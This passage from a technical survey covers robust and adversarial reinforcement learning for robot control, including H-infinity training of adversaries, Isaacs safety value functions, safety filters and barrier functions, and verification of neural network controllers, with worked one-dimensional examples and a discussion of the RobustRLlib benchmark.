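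Han, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, use the constraint

average of [V(x′) − V(x)] < average of [η|w| − (1 + a)c],

where x′ is the next state, c is the distance of the tracked variables from their reference, and η and a are positive constants. They train V to predict the sum of costs over a finite horizon, while an adversary maximises c minus a charge proportional to |w|. Neither c nor |w| is squared, so the constraint concerns total magnitudes instead of energies. For a linear loop with one disturbance and one output, the largest ratio of total magnitudes is the peak gain, not the H-infinity norm.

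Their theorem also requires V to lie between two fixed multiples of the cost c. This can fail if c omits velocities. For example, c would be zero as a pole swings through the upright position, so V would have to be zero there too, even though the pole is about to fall.

In the reported cart-pole simulations, the policy recovered from impulses four to six times the maximum control input, while the other methods almost always failed. The policy was also trained with a pole length of 0.5 and a cart mass of 1, then tested with lengths from 0.2 to 2.0 and masses from 0.4 to 2.0. For most of these combinations, the pole never fell. LQR did better only when a short pole was combined with a light cart.

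Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, apply the penalty to both players. Their method, DICARL, discourages the adversary from attacks that violate the inequality, as well as training the protagonist to satisfy it. The constraint is

average of [V(x′) − V(x)] ≤ ½ · average of [λ²|w| − |r|],

where r is the reward and λ sets the permitted gain.

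The method follows H-infinity theory only loosely. The theorem treats r as an error that should stay small when there is no disturbance, but a running robot earns reward by moving forward. The theorem also requires V to be non-negative, but Zhai and colleagues train V to match the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average and is negative for worse-than-average actions. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

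The tests used 100 combinations of masses for two body parts, with each mass between 0.1 and 1.9 times its training value. The table gives the number of combinations in which fewer than 2 per cent of episodes failed, averaged over seven seeds.

| Task | PPO | RARL | Domain randomisation | DICARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 59.2 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 36.3 | 40.6 | 33.3 | 44.1 |
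| HalfCheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 | 22.0 | 38.4 |

DICARL outperformed RARL on all four tasks and domain randomisation on three, even though domain randomisation trained on the test masses. A second experiment raised the adversary's force limit from 1.3 to 5.8. On the two pendulums, RARL's performance collapsed beyond a certain limit, while DICARL tolerated stronger adversaries. The limit made little difference on HalfCheetah, and both methods' performance fluctuated on Hopper.

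### A quadrotor in the wind

Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation and Its Application to Quadrotor*, do not learn a separate storage function. Their protagonist minimises, and their adversary maximises, the discounted sum J of

c − η²|w|²,

where c is the flight cost. This keeps the energy penalty of the H-infinity game. One pair of critics estimates J from the state and both players' actions, and each player follows the critic's gradient in its own direction. The algorithm raises η while the estimate of J is positive and lowers it while the estimate is negative.

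If J is at most 0, the discounted cost is at most η² times the discounted energy of that adversary's disturbance, but another disturbance could produce a higher ratio of cost to energy. The flight cost includes a constant bonus for staying in the air, so J can be negative even when the quadrotor tracks its target imperfectly in still air.

The test used a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, on three flight paths with random winds. In winds of up to 20 metres per second, the robust policy's average position error was 0.21 to 0.22 metres, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for DDPG, the next best method. In winds of up to 5 metres per second, DDPG was more accurate, with errors of 0.12 to 0.13 metres, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the robust policy.

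The four standard learners had trained only in winds of up to 5 metres per second, because they learned poorly in stronger ones. Part of the robust policy's advantage may therefore come from exposure to larger disturbances. Lee and Lee also report an "H-infinity norm", which they calculate as an average ratio of cost to wind energy. It was lowest for the robust policy in 11 of the 12 combinations of wind and flight path, but an average over random winds can be far below the true norm.

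### Quadrupeds under attack

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, train a four-legged robot against an adversary that pushes on its centre of mass with up to 100 newtons. The cost C is the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot earned, where the task is to follow velocity commands and keep the right posture and height. The protagonist must satisfy

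average of [η|w| − C + V(x) − V(x′)] > 0,

where V predicts future cost. The constraint becomes easier to meet when the robot moves into a better state. The protagonist maximises its PPO objective plus a multiple of the left side, and this multiple grows while the constraint fails.

Long and colleagues prove that if the inequality holds at every state the robot visits, the long-run average cost stays below η times the average force. But the proof assumes one particular adversary, and training enforces the inequality only on average. The algorithm also adjusts η after each round, moving it a tenth of the way towards the measured ratio of total cost to total force, so a protagonist that performs worse gets a looser constraint.

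Long and colleagues tested the policies in simulation on slopes, stairs and uneven ground, with a commanded speed of 1 metre per second. In one test, they applied a force of 150 newtons in a random direction for half a second, every four seconds. In another, they trained a new adversary against each frozen policy. The full method followed the command better than three alternatives in both tests, although they report these results as curves without summary numbers.

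The most informative comparison is with a version that kept the adversary but dropped the constraint. Under the sudden pushes, that version hardly moved forward and did worse than a policy trained with random forces. The constraint seems to have kept the adversary from overwhelming the learner, though it does not prove a gain bound.

In a harder task, a smaller quadruped, the Unitree A1, had to walk on its hind legs. The adversary could push with up to 50 newtons in training but never used more than 30. The resulting policy still fell less often under large pushes than one trained with random forces, except under a vertical force of 140 newtons, which may have lifted the light robot off the ground.

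### From simulation to hardware

Long and colleagues transferred their policies to real robots. A Unitree Aliengo climbed stairs, crossed an oily surface and jumped from platforms while people pulled and kicked it. The A1 stayed on its hind legs during random pushes and a collision with a 3-kilogram object. The policies can therefore work outside the simulator, but Long and colleagues report no failure rates for these demonstrations and no hardware trials of policies trained without the constraint or the adversary. Without such trials, the hardware results don't show how much H-infinity training helped beyond the randomised friction, motor strength and delays that all the policies were trained with.

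Zhai and colleagues trained an angular-velocity controller in simulation and used it on a real quadcopter without further training. The quadcopter flew through two racing gates with no load and with loads of 63 and 99 grams. They also compared the learned controller's tracking errors with those of a PID controller, the standard type on such aircraft, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

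| Axis | PID error | DICARL error |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.360 | 0.221 |
| Roll | 0.317 | 0.116 |
| Yaw | 0.051 | 0.072 |

The learned controller's error was 39 per cent lower in pitch and 63 per cent lower in roll, but 40 per cent higher in yaw. Zhai and colleagues also trained controllers with plain PPO and with Tessler and colleagues' noisy-action method, but compared those only in simulation. In that comparison, with 10 per cent noise on the motor signals, DICARL overshot its targets least in pitch and roll, and all three controllers oscillated strongly in yaw.

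## Games about staying in a safe set

An H-infinity bound limits a total over time, so a brief large error and a long small one count the same if their energies are equal. For a walking robot that must not fall, or a car that must not leave the road, the worst moment matters more than the total. Control engineers express this requirement as a different zero-sum game, in which the payoff is the smallest safety margin the system ever has. As in RARL, the adversary's disturbances have a hard size limit but no penalty on their energy.

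### The Isaacs equation for safety

The designer decides which states count as failure and chooses a safety margin g(x), a continuous function that is negative exactly at those states. For a car, g might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The payoff is the lowest value g takes during the run. The protagonist tries to raise this payoff and the adversary tries to lower it.

The safety value function V(x) is the payoff from state x under best play on both sides. If f(x, u, w) is the next state, V satisfies an equation named after Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of such games in the 1950s:

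V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

The first term is the current margin, the second is the smallest margin from the next step on, and V(x) is the smaller of the two. A large future margin therefore cannot make up for a failure now, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for energy gain adds present and future costs.

If V(x) is at least 0, the protagonist has an input that keeps V from decreasing at the next step, whatever the disturbance. It avoids failure forever by choosing such an input at every step. If V(x) is negative, the adversary can force a failure against any policy. The states where V is at least 0 therefore form the largest set that the protagonist can keep safe against every allowed disturbance.

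In the equation, the adversary chooses w after the protagonist has chosen u. This is the cautious order, because knowing u can only help the adversary and so can only lower V. It also suits modelling errors, since the force from an error in B depends on the command u at the same step.

### A safe interval by hand

Take the one-dimensional system x(t+1) = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 1. Failure means |x| > 1, so g(x) = 1 − |x|.

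To keep the next state within a distance r of zero for every w, the protagonist must bring 2.7x − 0.45u within r − 0.15 of zero. Its input can shift the state by at most 0.45, so this is possible when

|x| ≤ (r + 0.3) / 2.7.

Starting from r = 1, the formula gives the states from which the protagonist can survive one step, then two steps, and so on.

| Steps survived | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | No limit |
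|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest \|x\| | 1 | 0.481 | 0.289 | 0.218 | 0.192 | 0.176 |

The limit solves r = (r + 0.3)/2.7, so it is 0.3/1.7 ≈ 0.176, the figure given earlier for these force limits. At x = 0.2 the current margin g is 0.8, but the worst disturbance moves the state to 0.24, 0.35, 0.64 and then 1.43, even if the protagonist resists with full force. A controller that monitored only g would detect the danger too late.

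The order of moves matters if failure begins at 0.1 instead of 1. No state is safe when the protagonist commits first, because the adversary can shift the next state by 0.15. If the protagonist saw the push first, it could cancel the push and keep every state up to 0.1 safe.

### From a grid to a trained adversary

For a general system, the designer can store V on a grid, start with V = g and apply the Isaacs equation at every grid point until the values stop changing. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in nonlinear H-infinity control. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) identifies this growth as the main obstacle.

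*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) used such a grid for a simulated car whose five state variables were its two position coordinates, speed, heading and steering angle. The grid took 0.7 gigabytes and held about 91 million values, which corresponds to roughly 39 points per axis. At the same resolution, a grid for seven variables would take about a terabyte.

ISAACS replaces the grid with three neural networks: a protagonist, an adversary and a critic that estimates V after each pair of actions. They learn from a discounted version of the equation. Leaving out the averages over random actions, it is

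V(x) = (1 − δ) g(x) + δ · max over u of min over w of min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, w)) }.

As in ordinary reinforcement learning, discounting makes repeated updates converge but gives distant failures less weight. In the one-number system, the starting state x = 0.18 is outside the safe set, and the worst disturbance causes failure after six steps. With δ = 0.9 and V set equal to g at the failed state, the discounted value at x = 0.18 is +0.05, so the state looks safe. Values of δ closer to 1 reduce this error.

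Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a starting state and draw an adversary from a stored collection of earlier ones.
2. Simulate an episode and record every transition.
3. Update the critic and the current adversary several times for each update of the protagonist.
4. From time to time, play the stored protagonists and adversaries against each other, discard the worst, and draw the more successful adversaries more often in later episodes.

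The faster updates let the adversary follow the protagonist, as in the double-loop algorithm. The stored adversaries discourage the protagonist from relying on one opponent's behavior, which caused alternating training to fail on the linear system. A later algorithm, *MAGICS* (2024), accounts for how the critic and both players affect each other's updates, and has a proof of local convergence. Researchers have since applied it to larger problems, including a robot contest with 62 observed variables and 12 control inputs in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026).

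For the car, Hsu and colleagues could compare the learned policies with the grid solution. Policies trained without disturbances, or with random ones, became unsafe much more often as the permitted disturbance grew. The policy trained against the strongest adversary was about as robust as the grid solution.

### Filtering a task policy

A safety filter lets a designer use V without retraining the task policy. The simplest version, the least-restrictive filter, checks the lowest value V could take after the task policy's action. If that value is at least 0, the filter applies the action. Otherwise it applies the fallback action, which makes the lowest possible next value of V as high as it can be.

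For example, a cart might move according to x(t+1) = x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1, |w| ≤ 0.2 and walls at −5 and 5. For x between 0.2 and 5, V(x) is 5 − x. If the task policy always drives right with u = 1 and there happens to be no disturbance, the cart reaches 4, where another full step could take it to 5.2. The filter therefore sends it back to 3 at full speed, the task policy drives it to 4 again, and the cart keeps going back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

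A control barrier function produces a smoother response by limiting how much of the margin the controller may use in one step. It is a function h that is negative at every failed state. Wherever h is non-negative, some input must guarantee

h(next state) ≥ β(h(x)) for every allowed w,

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. As in Donti and colleagues' projection, the filter then replaces the task policy's action with the nearest input that meets the condition. With h = V and β(V) = V/2, the cart may use at most half its remaining margin at each step, so u can be at most (5 − x)/2 − 0.2. From 3 it moves to 3.8, 4.2 and 4.4, and it settles at 4.6. If the disturbance always pushes it towards the wall, it approaches 5 but never passes it.

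### The largest robust barrier function

Designers usually construct robust barrier functions from explicit equations of motion, and the result often covers only part of the largest safe set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* that the safety value function V is itself a robust barrier function on that entire set, for every β with β(r) ≤ r. The fallback action guarantees a next value of at least V(x), which is at least β(V(x)), so the filter always has an input to choose. Any input it chooses keeps V non-negative, so the same argument applies at the next state.

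Checking the condition directly would require a model to predict the next state. Oh and colleagues avoid this with the function

Q(x, u, w) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, w)) },

which a critic can learn from simulated transitions. The filter then looks for the u closest to the task action for which the minimum of Q(x, u, w) over w is at least β(V(x)).

Finding that minimum at every step would take too long, so a neural network estimates the worst w. The adversary from ordinary training is unsuitable because it has learned to respond to one protagonist, whereas the filter has to evaluate many possible actions. Oh and colleagues therefore train another adversary that takes both x and u as input, using actions from policies saved during several training runs.

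The first test was a pendulum that fails when it leans more than 60 degrees from upright. At that angle, gravity accelerates it outward by 8.66 and the worst disturbance adds 0.5, while full control provides 10 in the other direction. Integrating the accelerations shows that the controller can save a pendulum that passes through upright at up to about 3.0 radians per second. A barrier function derived by hand allows only 0.98 there, and a heuristic one from earlier work allows 0.5. The learned function covered nearly all of the safe set computed on a grid. Each of the three filters kept the pendulum safe in all 20 of its test runs, so the learned function's advantage was that it allowed more states.

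The second test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a quadruped with 36 state variables and 12 control inputs. The adversary could push anywhere on the torso with up to 50 newtons, and a run failed if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground.

| Controller | Safe runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Task policy without a filter | 16% |
| Least-restrictive filter | 38% |
| Learned barrier function | 100% |

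The least-restrictive filter also chattered, which often kept the robot from moving forward. With an exact V, both filters would be safe. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the learned V, which do more harm when the filter intervenes only at the last moment.

However, the test favours the barrier filter, because the adversary that attacked all three controllers was the network the filter uses to predict the worst push. A different adversary might find pushes that this network misses. Even against the same adversary, 50 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

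Avoiding failure can also conflict with finishing the task, since a robot can avoid falling into a gap by never jumping it. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a target set. The method first computes the part of the target where the robot can stay safely forever, then the states from which it can safely reach that part. In simulation, a filter that only avoided failure left the robot's hind legs on the near side of a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that also required reaching the far side made the robot jump, but the robot landed badly. With the full method, a real Go2 crossed the gap and stayed upright.

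### What a learned value function loses

The proofs assume that V solves the Isaacs equation exactly, but a trained critic only approximates it. The filter intervenes unnecessarily if V is too low and can allow a failure if V is too high, even with a barrier condition. For example, if the learned V for the cart is 0.5 too high everywhere, the barrier filter lets the cart settle at 5.1, beyond the wall.

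On the simulated car, Hsu and colleagues measured the critic's false-safe rate at 1.4 per cent and its false-unsafe rate at 20.4 per cent. The learned protagonist also failed from 10.4 per cent of the states that the grid solution could keep safe. They then tested four ways of deciding when to intervene, starting from states where the learned protagonist was known to be able to stay safe.

| Condition for allowing the task action | Safe runs |
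|---|---|
| Learned V is at least 0 | 94% |
| Learned V is at least 0.05 | 100% |
| A simulated run against the learned adversary stays safe | 99% |
| A 50-step plan stays safe against every allowed disturbance | 100% |

The threshold of 0.05 worked in this test, but no proof supports it and the designer has to tune it. Simulating a run against the learned adversary can make a dangerous action look safe if the adversary is poor, while a poor protagonist makes this check too cautious.

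The last method therefore uses the learned protagonist but not the learned adversary. It simulates the proposed action followed by the protagonist's actions, without disturbances, and designs a linear feedback law that keeps the system near this path. For each step, it then computes a set containing every state the allowed disturbances could produce. If none of these sets contains a failure state and the feedback stays within the actuator limits, the filter applies the proposed action. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed this check.

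Hsu and colleagues prove that a plan that passes with a horizon of H steps keeps the system safe for at least H + 1 steps. To guarantee safety for unlimited time, the plan must also end in a set where another controller is known to keep the system safe. The proof requires a bound on the error from linearising the dynamics. In the experiment, they instead enlarged the disturbance limits by 5 per cent, so the guarantee holds there only if that allowance is large enough.

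Oh and colleagues also recommend checking learned filters with methods such as statistical calibration on test data, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. Their proof for the network that proposes w covers only disturbance policies close to the learned one and assumes that the learned policy is locally the worst.

A designer can also try to prove that a trained network's safe set has the required properties. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) does this for one fixed backup controller and no disturbance, so the verified set may be smaller than the largest safe set and the proof does not cover a worst-case adversary. The proof also applies to a neural model of a small racing car, and it holds for the real car only if the two behave identically throughout the verified set. In tests on the real car, the filter prevented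 all violations of the safety constraints.

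## Testing and certifying a trained policy

For the simulated car with five state variables, a grid solution showed how far the learned policies fell short of the best possible ones. Most trained policies have no such reference, so a designer has to bracket the worst case from two sides. Running an adversary against the frozen policy gives a lower bound on the damage, because the true worst case is at least as bad as anything the adversary found. A certificate gives an upper bound, because it holds for every disturbance in its class. (For rewards the directions are reversed.)

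### Two bounds on one gain

With K = −6.6, the one-number system multiplies the undisturbed state by −0.27 at each step. With the same output and scaling as in the earlier table of five gains, a push of frequency ω has a gain of 0.695/|e^{iω} + 0.27|. The table below compares several adversaries with the certificate.

| Source of the bound | Gain |
|---|---|
| Steady push | at least 0.55 |
| Best push that can change only at every second step | at least 0.67 |
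| Independent random pushes, averaged over a long run | at least 0.72 |
| Push that alternates in sign | at least 0.95 |
| Certificate P = 60 | at most 0.96 |

The alternating push does the most damage because the state overshoots at every step and each new push is in the direction of the overshoot. A simulator that holds each of the adversary's actions for two steps cannot produce this push. The best adversary in that simulator does less damage than random noise that can change at every step.

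If the adversary never learned to alternate its pushes, a designer would measure a gain of 0.55 and think the policy safer than it is. The designer would also rank the policies incorrectly. Under steady pushes, the LQR gain scores 0.86, K = −6 scores 0.63 and K = −6.6 appears best, although its true norm is the highest of the three. The estimate of the tolerable error in A would also be too high, at 1.27 instead of the 0.73 found earlier.

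The upper bound comes from the bounded real lemma, which Zhang and colleagues use as a semidefinite test for any given gain. The level 0.96 passes if, with the disturbance penalty multiplied by 0.96², some P makes the lemma's matrix negative definite. With P = 60, the diagonal entries are −11.07 and −0.56, the off-diagonal entries are 2.43, and the determinant is 0.30, so the test succeeds. No P passes the test at the level 0.95. The two bounds therefore determine the norm to within 0.01, without a search over disturbances.

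### Quadratic constraints for a neural network

The lemma needs a linear controller. A neural network alternates linear layers with a simple nonlinear function, the activation, applied to each neuron separately. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, treat the activations much as robust control treats a modelling error. They separate them from the linear part and describe them only by inequalities. For a linear plant the method has five steps:

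1. Collect the inputs v and outputs a of all the neurons' activations. Everything else in the loop is then linear.
2. Assume limits on the inputs to the first layer, and work out from the weights how large the inputs to each later layer can become.
3. On each neuron's interval, find two lines through its equilibrium point that enclose the activation. If the equilibrium is at zero and the lines have slopes α and β, then (a − αv)(βv − a) ≥ 0. Engineers call this a sector bound.
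4. Search for a positive definite P and a nonnegative weight for each neuron such that the change in xᵀPx over one step, plus the weighted sum of these products, is negative for every nonzero combination of x and a. This is a linear matrix inequality, so a semidefinite program can solve it.
5. Require the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 to lie inside the region where the limits from step 2 hold, and among the solutions choose one with a large ellipsoid.

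The weighted sum is never negative for the real network, so xᵀPx must fall at every step. A state that starts in the ellipsoid therefore stays there and converges to the target, and the limits from step 2 remain valid throughout.

A single neuron on the familiar plant shows why step 2 matters. Let the policy be u = 6 tanh(x), so that the next state is 2.7(x − tanh x). Over all states, the tightest sector for tanh has slopes from 0 to 1. That sector includes a neuron that always outputs zero, which leaves the plant uncontrolled, so no P exists. For |x| ≤ 1.4, the lower slope rises to 0.632, and the loop multiplies the state by at most 2.7 × 0.368 = 0.99. The method then certifies every starting state in that interval. The real loop diverges beyond 1.41, so the certificate misses very few starting states that converge. Assuming a wider interval in step 2 would admit more states but reduce the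 lower slope, and the search would fail.

With many neurons the bound is usually looser, because the inequality also covers hypothetical networks in which every neuron behaves as badly as its sector permits. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) accepts the same conservatism to keep the problem solvable. Some trade-off between conservatism and computation is unavoidable. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) points out that deciding whether a loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even when the network has one neuron. Because the test is conservative, a failed search does not show that the policy is unsafe.

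Modelling errors enter through integral quadratic constraints (IQCs). Let p be the input of the error Δ and q its output. The designer passes both through a known filter, calls the result r, and requires

Σ rᵀMr ≥ 0, summed from the start up to any time,

for a known matrix M. With no filter and a gain limit of b, the condition is Σ (b²|p|² − |q|²) ≥ 0, which describes the errors in the small gain theorem. Filters can express more, such as delays or limits on a function's slope. Adding rᵀMr to the inequality in step 4 gives a P that works for every error satisfying the constraint.

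Yin and colleagues applied this to a pendulum controller with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, which they had trained by policy gradient. They replaced sin θ in the gravity term with θ and treated the difference, θ − sin θ, as Δ. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), this difference is at most 8.7 per cent of the angle. They modelled the motor's torque limit with a separate sector. They obtained an ellipse of starting angles and speeds from which the nonlinear pendulum provably returns to upright. Their second example was a vehicle steering problem with four states and an uncertain actuator.

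Describing the neurons more precisely quickly enlarges the problem. An IQC that relates each neuron's output at one step to its output at the next adds one state per neuron, so for a two-state plant and 64 neurons, P would grow from 3 independent entries to 2,211.

The same approach can bound an energy gain instead of proving stability. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) searches for a storage function that satisfies the dissipation inequality for the loop containing the network, and minimises the gain that this function certifies. It replaces the inequalities with sum-of-squares conditions, which again give a semidefinite program.

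### Reachable sets and branch-and-bound

Another kind of certificate is a set that contains every state the system can reach. Reach-SDP computes such sets by semidefinite programming. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) lists it alongside the IQC methods and a third family based on mixed-integer programs.

Newer tools use bounds that take less computation, and they use many more of them. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, bounds each operation in the control loop above and below by linear functions of that operation's inputs. It then combines these bounds into one linear bound on the quantity of interest over a box of states.

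The one-neuron policy shows the benefit of linear bounds. For x between −1 and 1, bounding 2.7x and 2.7 tanh x separately places the next state within ±4.76, because it allows x to be 1 in one term and −1 in the other. Splitting the interval at zero allows a tighter linear bound. For x between 0 and 1, tanh x lies between 0.762x and x, so the next state lies between 0 and 0.64, and the negative half is symmetric. If an adversary can also push with a force of up to 1, which moves this plant by up to 0.15, the bound on |x| rises to 0.79. Repeating the calculation from each new bound gives 0.51, 0.26 and 0.17, and the bound settles near 0.15. These upper bounds hold against every adversary with this hard force limit, the kind that RARL trains, whether or not any training run would find the worst one.

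The verifier proves stability by checking that a Lyapunov function decreases throughout a box. It leaves out a small area around the target because the decrease is zero at the target itself. If the bound on a box is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The run ends with the property verified, falsified or unknown.

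When a verifier falsifies a property, it returns a state that violates the property. The designer can add that state to the training data, retrain and check again. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) recommends this loop because adversarial training alone often lacks formal guarantees. The verifier searches for violations as an adversary does, but it can also prove that none exist.

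Verification is difficult for large systems because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Splitting the range of each of the quadruped's 36 state variables once would produce 69 billion boxes, though the verifier avoids unnecessary splits. Li and colleagues built the tool to scale further than semidefinite or mixed-integer methods, but their introductory examples have only one and two states, and one of them uses a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Exact checks are harder still for large state spaces and deep networks, according to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), which therefore uses bound propagation. Work on exact methods continues in *Hyperlyve* (2026), which uses parallel enumeration to seek exact Lyapunov certificates for deep networks.

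The policies that Donti and colleagues certify by design avoid the problem because their guarantee comes from the projection rather than from an analysis of the network.

### RobustRLlib

Policies for large robots are mostly tested rather than certified, and until recently each laboratory tested its own method on its own disturbances. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts 17 robust learning methods and 6 standard ones behind one interface and applies 273 perturbations to them. The main comparison covers 14 of the robust methods and all 6 standard ones on 220 perturbations, in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Half of these perturbations test online methods, which learn by interacting with a simulator, and half test offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Each method was trained with five random seeds, and each frozen policy then ran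 for 20 episodes per perturbation. On most tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a good reference policy.

The perturbations come in four levels. For the walking robots, gravity, body shape and actuator strength each change by 10 per cent at the first level and 40 per cent at the last. Both robust and standard methods did worse as the changes grew, and the robust methods' lead fell from 10.3 points at the first level to 5.1 at the last.

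Some of that lead comes from better base algorithms, so it is fairer to compare each robust method with the non-robust algorithm it builds on.

| Type of method | Methods compared | Gain over own base learner (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule or observations | 3 | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, disturbed or randomised simulator | 2 | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 1 | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
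| Offline, altered data | 1 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generated futures | 3 | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The last type leads the average standard learner by 9.8 points, but its lead over its own base learner is only a quarter as large. The offline methods may gain less because their recorded data do not cover the changed conditions. The intervals reflect variation between training seeds, but not how a type's results would change if it included other methods, and two of the five types are represented by a single method.

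### Did robustness carry over?

Pinto and colleagues found in 2017 that training against adversarial forces also helped with altered mass and friction. Chen and colleagues tested such transfer more widely on Hopper, using 22 perturbations of the observations, actions, dynamics and timing. The disturbance a method was designed for was a poor guide to where it did best. Among the online methods, ATLA-SA, which trains against a learned adversary that falsifies the observations, did best under observation errors, as intended, but also under action errors. Domain randomisation, built on SAC, did best under changed dynamics and also under delays, which it had not trained on.

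Control theory may explain the first result. Observation errors and action errors both reach the plant through the actuators, so a policy trained against one is also partly trained against the other. But ATLA-SA also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for plain PPO, and had a memory of the last 100 steps. Either difference could explain part of its lead.

Transfer broke down when several changes occurred together. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline methods, ATLA-SA and RORL, under combinations of changes that roboticists had used in earlier work on transfer from simulation. For Hopper, these were altered friction, masses and motor strength; shoves to the torso; noisy torques; and commands that arrived one or two control steps late. Both methods fell below half their undisturbed score. Altered dynamics lowered scores more than any other single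 source. Delay had the second-largest effect on Hopper, where it alone lowered the score by about two thirds, although a control step lasts only 8 milliseconds. On an arm that pushes an object, moving the goal had the second-largest effect and lowered the score by a quarter.

The size of a change did not predict its harm either. In a test of a robot policy that works from camera images and language, blur altered the images by only 13 per cent but cut performance to a third. A brightness change altered them seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

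A policy can also maintain its score while failing on something the score doesn't measure. On a drawer-opening task, PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6 per cent success rate of SPiDR, a method that also limits a safety cost. However, none of the PPO policy's episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain, compared with 84 per cent of SPiDR's. PPO's training objective did not include this limit, so the failure is unsurprising, but a test that measured only task success would have missed it.

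### Adversarial training against domain randomisation

Domain randomisation often does at least as well as adversarial training on worst-case tests, even though it trains on the average over many simulators. The one-number system suggests why. Suppose the true A is equally likely to be 2.2 or 3.2, and we evaluate each gain by its LQR cost from x = 1.

| Gain K | How chosen | Average cost | Worst cost |
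|---|---|---|---|
| −5.20 | LQR for A = 2.7 | 68 | 108 |
| −5.75 | Lowest average cost | 47 | 54 |
| −6 | Lowest worst cost | 49 | 49 |

Randomisation achieves about nine tenths of the possible improvement in the worst cost, because the cost rises steeply near instability and the bad model dominates the average that the learner minimises. By contrast, if the reward simply stops when a robot falls, a policy that falls in one simulator out of fifty loses only about 2 per cent of its average reward, so randomised training does little to correct the fault. An adversary that chooses the simulator would keep choosing the one in which the policy falls.

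The experiments mostly show that a plain adversary isn't enough. In tests by Tanabe and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues, domain randomisation beat RARL on most tasks, but each group's new adversarial method beat domain randomisation on most tasks.

RobustRLlib doesn't settle the question, because its average for disturbed and randomised simulators combines results from RARL and domain randomisation. On the walking tasks of the main comparison, domain randomisation trained policies on variations of up to 10 per cent in gravity, body shape and actuator strength, and the test varied the same three quantities. RARL trained them against an adversary that pushed on the feet and, for HalfCheetah, the torso. Domain randomisation also used SAC as its base learner, while RARL used PPO and TRPO. Chen and colleagues found that methods of SAC's type generally scored higher on walking tasks, whatever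 their approach to robustness. A fair comparison would use the same base learner and number of training steps for both methods, and test them on changes that neither had trained on.

### How much a certificate leaves out

Many who work on learned controllers object that only simple models can be certified. A proof about a two-state pendulum is of little use to someone whose robot has 36 states and feet that slip. The usual reply is that training with an adversary guarantees nothing, even against the class of disturbances the adversary can apply, as the steady push on K = −6.6 showed.

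Delay is a fair test of both positions. On the one-number system, K = −6 has the best certificate available, which covers every error in A with a gain below 1, including errors that vary or act late. If the actuator responds one step late, the state obeys x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 2.7x(t−1) and grows by 64 per cent a step. No fixed gain can stabilise this plant with a one-step delay. The certificate is still correct, because the delay amounts to an error with a gain of 5.4, well above the limit of 1. A designer who thought of delays could have found the instability with a line of algebra.

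An engineer who had not thought of delays would have learned more from a broad test suite than from a certificate. To measure the performance loss on Hopper, Chen and colleagues needed only a simulator in which commands could arrive late. Tests are good at finding kinds of error that nobody had put in the model. Once a kind of error is known, a certificate can cover all errors of that kind up to a stated size. That size has to come from measurements on the machine, which are themselves tests, and if they miss the largest error, the certificate does not cover it.
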